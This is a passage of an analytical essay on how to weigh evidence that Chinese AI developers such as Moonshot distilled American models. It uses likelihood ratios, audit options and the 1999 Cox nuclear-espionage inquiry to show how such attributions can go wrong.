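Any of these records would be stronger evidence when combined with another. A payment between two labs could be for almost anything, but a payment made on the same day that one lab gave the other access to a shared folder would need explaining. Outsiders can rarely get such records unless a court or legislature demands them.

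The number of people involved affects how long an arrangement could stay secret. If $n$ people know about it and each has a chance $q$ of revealing it in any year, independently of the others, the chance that it stays secret for $t$ years is

$$(1-q)^{nt}$$

If $q$, the chance that each person reveals the secret in a given year, is 1 per cent, a secret shared by five people has an 86 per cent chance of lasting three years, while one shared by 50 people has a 22 per cent chance. The 1 per cent figure is only illustrative, but the calculation suggests that a few executives could secretly give a partner access to a model for years, whereas two labs would struggle to hide many engineers working together.

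### Nvidia's work with DeepSeek

No public evidence confirms that a leading lab has covertly helped a state-linked rival. The best-documented help for a Chinese developer is Nvidia's support for DeepSeek. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, described that support in a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary. His committee had obtained Nvidia's records, and evidence of a private arrangement would typically become public that way.

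Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) took its headline from a phrase in those records, "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". The phrase closely matches DeepSeek's own V3 report, as does the letter's figure for V3's GPU-hours, so the phrase is poor evidence that Nvidia helped design the model. The committee may have other documents that show what Nvidia's engineers did.

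The rest of the letter describes a supplier supporting a customer. Nvidia proposed to offer DeepSeek's model as a ready-made package for businesses, and it used R1 to write some of the small programs that run on its chips. It therefore had ordinary commercial reasons to want DeepSeek's models to run well on its hardware. The House Select Committee on China acknowledges that DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist and appeared to be a civilian research company. The letter calls Nvidia's support "extensive", but also says that Nvidia considered DeepSeek a partner deserving "standard technical support".

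The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military* emphasises the military's use of the models, which came after Nvidia's help. The letter cites procurement records and other reports that Chinese military hospitals and mobilisation offices had started to use DeepSeek's models. Anyone can download those models, so the military's use of them doesn't show that the state had directed DeepSeek's work, or that Nvidia knew the military would use them. Even by the committee's account, Nvidia gave engineering advice about its own chips. The letter doesn't suggest that Nvidia passed on a rival lab's weights, data or answers.

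### Meta, Alibaba and Thinking Machines

The accusation that sounds most like secret cooperation came from Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta). In April 2025 she told a Senate subcommittee that the company had started briefing Chinese officials on artificial intelligence and other technologies in 2015, when it hoped to enter the Chinese market. She drew a "straight line" from those briefings to the Chinese military's use of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality".

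The dates make that line hard to follow. Wynn-Williams left Meta in 2017, and both Llama and DeepSeek date from 2023. She could have first-hand knowledge of the briefings, but not of any help with modern language models. Meta also published Llama's weights and described its design in papers, which is a simpler explanation for its use in China. DeepSeek's first large model mostly followed that design. Meta did help in that sense, but the help was available to everyone. If Wynn-Williams is right about the briefings, they are evidence that Meta sought favour with a government, but not that it secretly gave its technology to a rival lab.

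Alibaba disclosed that by March 2024 it had invested about $800 million in Moonshot for a stake of about 36 per cent. The Financial Times reported that part of the investment was credits for Alibaba's cloud computing service. Alibaba's Qwen models compete with Moonshot's, so Alibaba was helping a rival obtain computing power.

But Alibaba published the investment in its accounts. A large shareholder has an obvious reason to want the company to succeed, so the stake would give Alibaba a motive and a channel for sharing Qwen's data or methods with Moonshot. It isn't evidence that Alibaba did so, and it has little bearing on the American accusations about K3, in which the alleged source is Claude.

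When Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning Inkling, the help went from China to the United States. Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines could produce the data on its own computers without Moonshot's cooperation or knowledge. Thinking Machines disclosed its use of K2.5. If it hadn't, an outsider might still have found traces of Kimi in Inkling's answers, but those traces wouldn't have shown whether the two companies had a private agreement or Thinking Machines had downloaded the model on its own.

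## How should the evidence be combined, and how sure can anyone be?

A wrong name, a short lag or a batch of suspicious accounts rarely settles a dispute about a model's origin by itself. Investigators have to combine such findings, and the result depends on how often each would turn up if the developer had received no help, and on whether several share a cause.

### Likelihood ratios

A finding's likelihood ratio compares how probable it is if the developer received help with how probable it is if the developer did not:

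$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{help})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{no help})}$$

To update an opinion, multiply the odds held before the finding by this ratio. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that an investigator starts with even odds that a developer copied a rival by deliberately training its model on the rival's answers. The model sometimes gives the rival's name as its own, and it writes like the rival's model. If 60 per cent of models from developers who copied show each sign, compared with 20 per cent of other models, each sign favours copying by 3 to 1. If the signs are also independent within each group, 36 per cent of the copiers' models show both, compared with 4 per cent of the others. That raises the odds of copying to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent.

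But text from the rival's chatbot is all over the web, and a model could learn both the name and the style from it. If the two signs always appear together for this reason, the second adds nothing to the first. Both would appear in 60 per cent of the copiers' models and 20 per cent of the others, so the ratio would still be 3 and the chance of copying only 75 per cent. Such a link is plausible, because OLMo-3 started to call itself Claude largely as a result of learning Claude's style.

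The starting odds matter as much as the signs.

| Chance of copying before the evidence | After one sign | After two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 92% | 97% |

A sceptic who starts at 10 per cent and an official who starts at 80 per cent can both reason correctly from the same two signs and still disagree. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would bring both above 99 per cent. Account records that lead to named employees might be that strong for someone who can inspect them.

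### Why the same signs say little about the causal share

Copying could have supplied a small or a large part of the model's gain. An investigator might start with a 50 per cent chance that there was no copying, a 40 per cent chance that copying supplied a small part of the gain and a 10 per cent chance that it supplied a large part. Training on a thousand everyday answers can change the name a model gives itself, so a small amount of copying might produce both signs as easily as a large amount.

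| Possibility | Before | After two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| No copying | 50% | 10% |
| Copying, small causal share | 40% | 72% |
| Copying, large causal share | 10% | 18% |

If the developer copied, the odds on a large share are 1 to 4, both before and after the evidence. The overall chance of a large share rises from 10 to 18 per cent only because the evidence makes innocence less probable. More evidence of the same kind could never raise that chance above 20 per cent.

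To change those odds, an investigator needs a finding whose probability depends on whether the causal share is large or small, such as the result of retraining the model without the rival's answers. A slowdown after the rival blocks access could also help, but other causes can be hard to rule out, as Z.ai's late GLM-5.5 shows. The chip rule arrived in the same month, and The Business Times puts the new model at roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, and larger models take longer to train. If a delay had a 60 per cent chance under a large causal share and a 50 per cent chance under a small one, observing it would multiply the odds by only 1.2.

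### Recurring errors

Proof that a team is skilled doesn't rule out outside help, or the reverse, because a skilled team chooses better questions and gets more from the same answers. The American and Chinese governments tend to treat skill and help as alternatives, but both could be partly right. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes the American security agencies calling distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, answered that China's progress reflected its self-reliance and its strength in science.

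Another error is to look only at followers that succeeded. Suppose 80 of 100 developers train on a rival's outputs and 20 don't, and one in ten of each group catches up. Eight of the ten successful developers will have copied, so copying will appear to explain their success. But it made no difference, which investigators would find if they also counted the 72 copiers that failed. The public accusations concern companies prominent enough to worry US officials, and don't include a count of the developers that distilled the same American models and failed to catch up.

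Observers who underrate a developer can also overstate the evidence that it had help. Suppose they thought it had a 5 per cent chance of building a strong model alone and a 50 per cent chance with help. The release of a strong model then seems to favour help by 10 to 1. If a fair estimate of its chance alone was 25 per cent, the ratio is only 2 to 1, and the other factor of five comes from their underestimate. An analyst can guard against this by writing down a forecast before the release, based on the developer's earlier models.

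The last common error is to take statements at face value when they come from parties with a stake in the outcome. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a company would accuse a developer that had done nothing wrong, either by mistake or for advantage. The accusation's likelihood ratio then can't exceed 20, however damning the company's unpublished records are said to be. Three agencies repeating the company's information don't raise that limit unless they have evidence of their own.

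A denial usually carries even less weight, because guilty and innocent companies both have reason to issue one. Its wording may still be informative. According to VOA, Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation. That denial is about what caused the gains, so it could be true even if Moonshot had collected millions of another model's answers that turned out to be of little use. An admission against the speaker's interest, such as Musk's testimony that xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs, is much better evidence.

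### China's warheads and the 1999 inquiries

In 1999 the US government faced the same two questions about China's nuclear warheads: whether China had obtained secret American designs, and how far they had advanced its weapons. The investigators had access to secret intelligence and scientists from the American weapons laboratories, so they were far better placed to answer them than anyone studying K3 from outside.

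A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, published the more alarming account. *China Nuclear Spying Allegations* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999) summarizes the committee's finding that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on American ballistic missiles. The committee also judged that the thefts had saved China years of effort and given it design information "on a par with our own".

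The intelligence agencies had published their own conclusions a month earlier. Robert Walpole, a senior intelligence officer, led a team that included weapons designers, and a panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed its work. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) says the team found that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its development of future weapons. But China had also learned from conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified documents, contact with foreign scientists and its own research. The team wrote that the relative contribution of each source "cannot be determined".

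So the assessment answered whether China had received secret information, but not how much that information had helped. Even the first answer was incomplete. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds China Pilfered U.S. Nuclear Secrets* (1999), a senior intelligence official said the experts didn't know whether China had acquired documents or blueprints. He added, "We can't determine how much they got" from espionage.

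The assessment explains why the share was so hard to estimate. Espionage had let China concentrate on promising designs and avoid worse ones. To calculate the time saved, the team would have needed to know which dead ends Chinese scientists would otherwise have explored and for how long. It couldn't have learned that even from a complete list of the stolen documents. The team did set one limit on the effect of the spying, because it found that the secrets had not yet led to any apparent modernisation of China's deployed strategic force.

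Four specialists associated with Stanford University then criticised the Cox report in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). They object that the committee discussed the alleged thefts but not the other sources of Chinese progress, and that it offered no support for its "years of effort" claim. They add that China had run a highly competent weapons programme for decades. Someone who forgot that would be too ready to attribute a modern Chinese warhead to theft.

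The main public evidence was a classified Chinese document that an agent had brought to the CIA unasked. It referred to information related to the W-88, a compact warhead on American submarine missiles, and China had tested a possibly similar warhead some years before. Johnston and colleagues argue that if the document contained unpublished details, it would show that China had access to secrets, but not where they had leaked or how much of the tested warhead came from those secrets.

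Some of the critics' arguments are weaker. Panofsky, a physicist, thought it extremely difficult to develop a new warhead without nuclear tests, which China had promised to stop. His point applies to what China could do with stolen designs in the future, not to the warhead it had already tested. The critics also acknowledge that some of the supporting evidence may have remained classified. One of them worked at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory whose security the committee had attacked, and their editor had once directed the lab. Cox's office responded with a paper by Nicholas Rostow, which the Project on Defense Alternatives lists alongside the critique.

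The committee's unanimity was weaker evidence than it looked, because Democratic leaders had decided not to turn the report into a political contest. John Spratt, a Democratic congressman, later released a long statement that contradicted many of the report's main conclusions. Two senior Energy Department officials had given the Senate conflicting accounts of the damage. The committee relied heavily on the more pessimistic one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side*.

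President Clinton, whose administration was being criticized for its handling of the affair, had an interest in the opposite conclusion. The Congressional Research Service (2000) quotes him as saying that China had "at best, only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in 15 years, partly because of American engagement. Two weeks later the damage assessment supported a similar point about deployed weapons, but not his explanation. A statement from someone with a stake in the conclusion can be accurate, but it needs support from someone with less at stake.

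The Cox report also exaggerated how tightly the Chinese state controlled its own organisations. Johnston and colleagues write that the committee took an official's Communist Party membership as proof that party leaders directed the official's organisation, when in practice ministries and the military bargained and competed. The equivalent mistake in the AI dispute would be to treat China's power to compel Moonshot as evidence that it ordered Moonshot to distil Claude.

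### How to state confidence

Investigators of cyberattacks have long had to name a culprit from incomplete technical evidence. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) describes attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty, rather than a problem that is either solved or impossible. The process has three levels: how the attackers got in, what kind of operation it was, and who was responsible and why. Evidence that settles one level may do little to settle the next.

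An accusation of distillation has similar layers. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an analyst is 95 per cent sure that one organisation ran a set of accounts and, if so, 90 per cent sure that it was a particular developer. If both claims are true, there is an 80 per cent chance that the developer trained its new model on the answers, and if it did, a 25 per cent chance that those answers supplied a large part of the gain. The chance that the first two claims are both true is about 86 per cent. It falls to 68 per cent for the first three and 17 per cent for all four, so a single label of "high confidence" would hide how unlikely the whole accusation is to be true.

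American intelligence standards also distinguish the probability of an event from confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence. We can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a developer might also put the chance of copying at 50 per cent, but with low confidence, since one new document could change that estimate a lot. Under the standards, analysts should not state a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

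The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI would have been clearer if the agencies had stated their confidence in each claim. They wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, but stated without qualification that the companies had distilled American models and that this was the core of the companies' strategy. The distillation claim deserves more confidence than the strategy claim because it could rest on account records.

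Walpole gave his team better instructions in 1999, asking its members to separate what they knew, what they didn't know, what they couldn't know, what they judged from evidence and what they speculated from experience. The difference between not knowing and being unable to know is especially useful here. Outsiders don't know whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, but Moonshot's records might settle it. Nobody has records of how good K3 would have been without those answers. Moonshot could only estimate that, by running a new experiment.

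### What disclosure could prove

Ambuj Tewari, a statistician interviewed in the University of Michigan's *Unpacking DeepSeek*, says the burden of proof is on the accuser. He adds that OpenAI would struggle to prove its case against DeepSeek, because DeepSeek had published its final model but not its training data.

| Disclosure | What it could support | What it would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
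| Developer's training logs | The run began from random weights and took as long as claimed | Where the data came from, and whether the log is genuine |
| Dated intermediate checkpoints | How capable the model was before a rival's release | That the developer had no earlier help |
| Records of training data | The source of each listed example | That the list is complete and the labels are right |
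| Outside audit of the developer | The logs, data and weights agree with one another | That no help reached the developer through another model or its staff |
| Accuser's account records | Who sent the queries | What they did with the answers |
| Accuser's copies of the prompts | What the sender probably wanted | Which model learned from the answers, and how much |
| Results of a test for a hidden mark | Marked answers reached the model | By what route, and how much they helped |

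An audit would be the developer's strongest option, because an auditor could check the records against one another. The auditor could take one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training on the declared data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer had added undeclared examples during that stretch, the weights should differ by more than rounding errors. The auditor would also check that the last checkpoint matched the published model.

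An auditor wouldn't have to read all the data. If 1 per cent of a fine-tuning set came from Claude, a random sample of 300 examples would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one Claude answer. If only 0.1 per cent did, the auditor would need about 3,000. Recognising the answer would be harder than sampling it, especially if the developer had translated or reworded it. The provider could help by giving the auditor its copies of the suspected answers, so that neither company had to show its records to the other.

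Even a thorough audit of the final model could miss indirect help. A developer could train a private model on Claude's answers, use that model to write training examples for the final one, and truthfully list those examples as its own model's work. DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to write examples for V3, so this wouldn't look unusual. The audit would have to cover every model that supplied training data, and perhaps the models that supplied data to train those.

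Fine-tuning on a rival's answers takes so little computing power that checking the developer's total chip use wouldn't distinguish it from ordinary experiments.

A developer's refusal to disclose its training records is weak evidence of distillation, because the records would show rivals which data recipes work and might reveal chips that the developer wasn't supposed to have. An accuser also has legitimate reasons for secrecy, since publishing its detection methods would help future distillers evade them. A confidential audit would reduce both problems if both sides trusted the auditor.

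### The cost of being wrong

How sure officials need to be depends on what they intend to do. Let $G$ be the benefit of acting if the accusation is true and $C$ the cost of acting if it is false. Acting is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that the accusation is true satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

Suppose better checks on new accounts would bring nine units of benefit if a rival was distilling and do one unit of harm if it wasn't. A company should introduce them if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of distillation. If sanctions would bring two units of benefit against a guilty developer and do three units of harm to an innocent one, officials should impose them only if they see more than a 60 per cent chance that the developer is guilty.

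Officials also need the probability of the claim that matters to their decision. Sanctions for theft depend mainly on whether the developer took something unlawfully, while the case for chip controls depends more on the causal share. If officials overestimate that share, they may expect blocking accounts to restore the American lead, and be surprised when Chinese developers keep up through their own research. If they underestimate it, they may spend years tightening chip rules while followers make up much of the difference by using American models' answers.

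The November chip rule doesn't depend on an answer to either question. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers data centres anywhere that give a company headquartered in China access to more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide.

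A Chinese developer that never queried Claude therefore faces the same limit as one that queried it millions of times. The limit will burden some developers more than others because they differ in how much they rely on overseas chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do. If officials justify such a rule as a response to distillation, it may most burden the companies with the fewest chips in China rather than those that copied most.

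The Cox report shows the harm an overstated accusation can do. After its conclusions became public, China postponed or cancelled technical exchanges with American laboratories, including planned work on detecting nuclear tests. Wider political alarm over China also did harm. Even before the Cox committee reported, Congress had voted without holding hearings to move control of satellite exports back to the State Department. By late 1999 the department couldn't process applications predictably, some foreign customers no longer wanted American satellites, and university research satellites had come under munitions rules. Johnston and colleagues add that the Cox report cast suspicion on Asian-born staff throughout American industry. According to Stanford Magazine's *On Chinese Spying, They Beg to Differ*, it probably also tainted public opinion of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist charged with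 mishandling classified material.

Complacency also did harm. According to the damage assessment, China's ambitious effort to collect American weapons secrets had begun by the late 1970s, so it had run for about 20 years. A presidential advisory panel under the former senator Warren Rudman criticised the alarm over the affair, writing that "possible damage has been minted as probable disaster". But the same panel found that the Energy Department had a dismal record of resisting security measures. Security was weak, even though nobody could measure how much China had gained as a result.

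AI companies can likewise improve their security before anyone settles where K3's abilities came from. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor arguing that governments can't stop software at the border, so companies should strengthen their own defences. Experts who reviewed the weapons laboratories recommended very strict protection for the most sensitive information and fewer restrictions on material that was already largely public. An AI company following this advice would guard its weights, unpublished data recipes and hidden reasoning most closely, and would have less reason to treat every foreign-born researcher or published paper as a leak.
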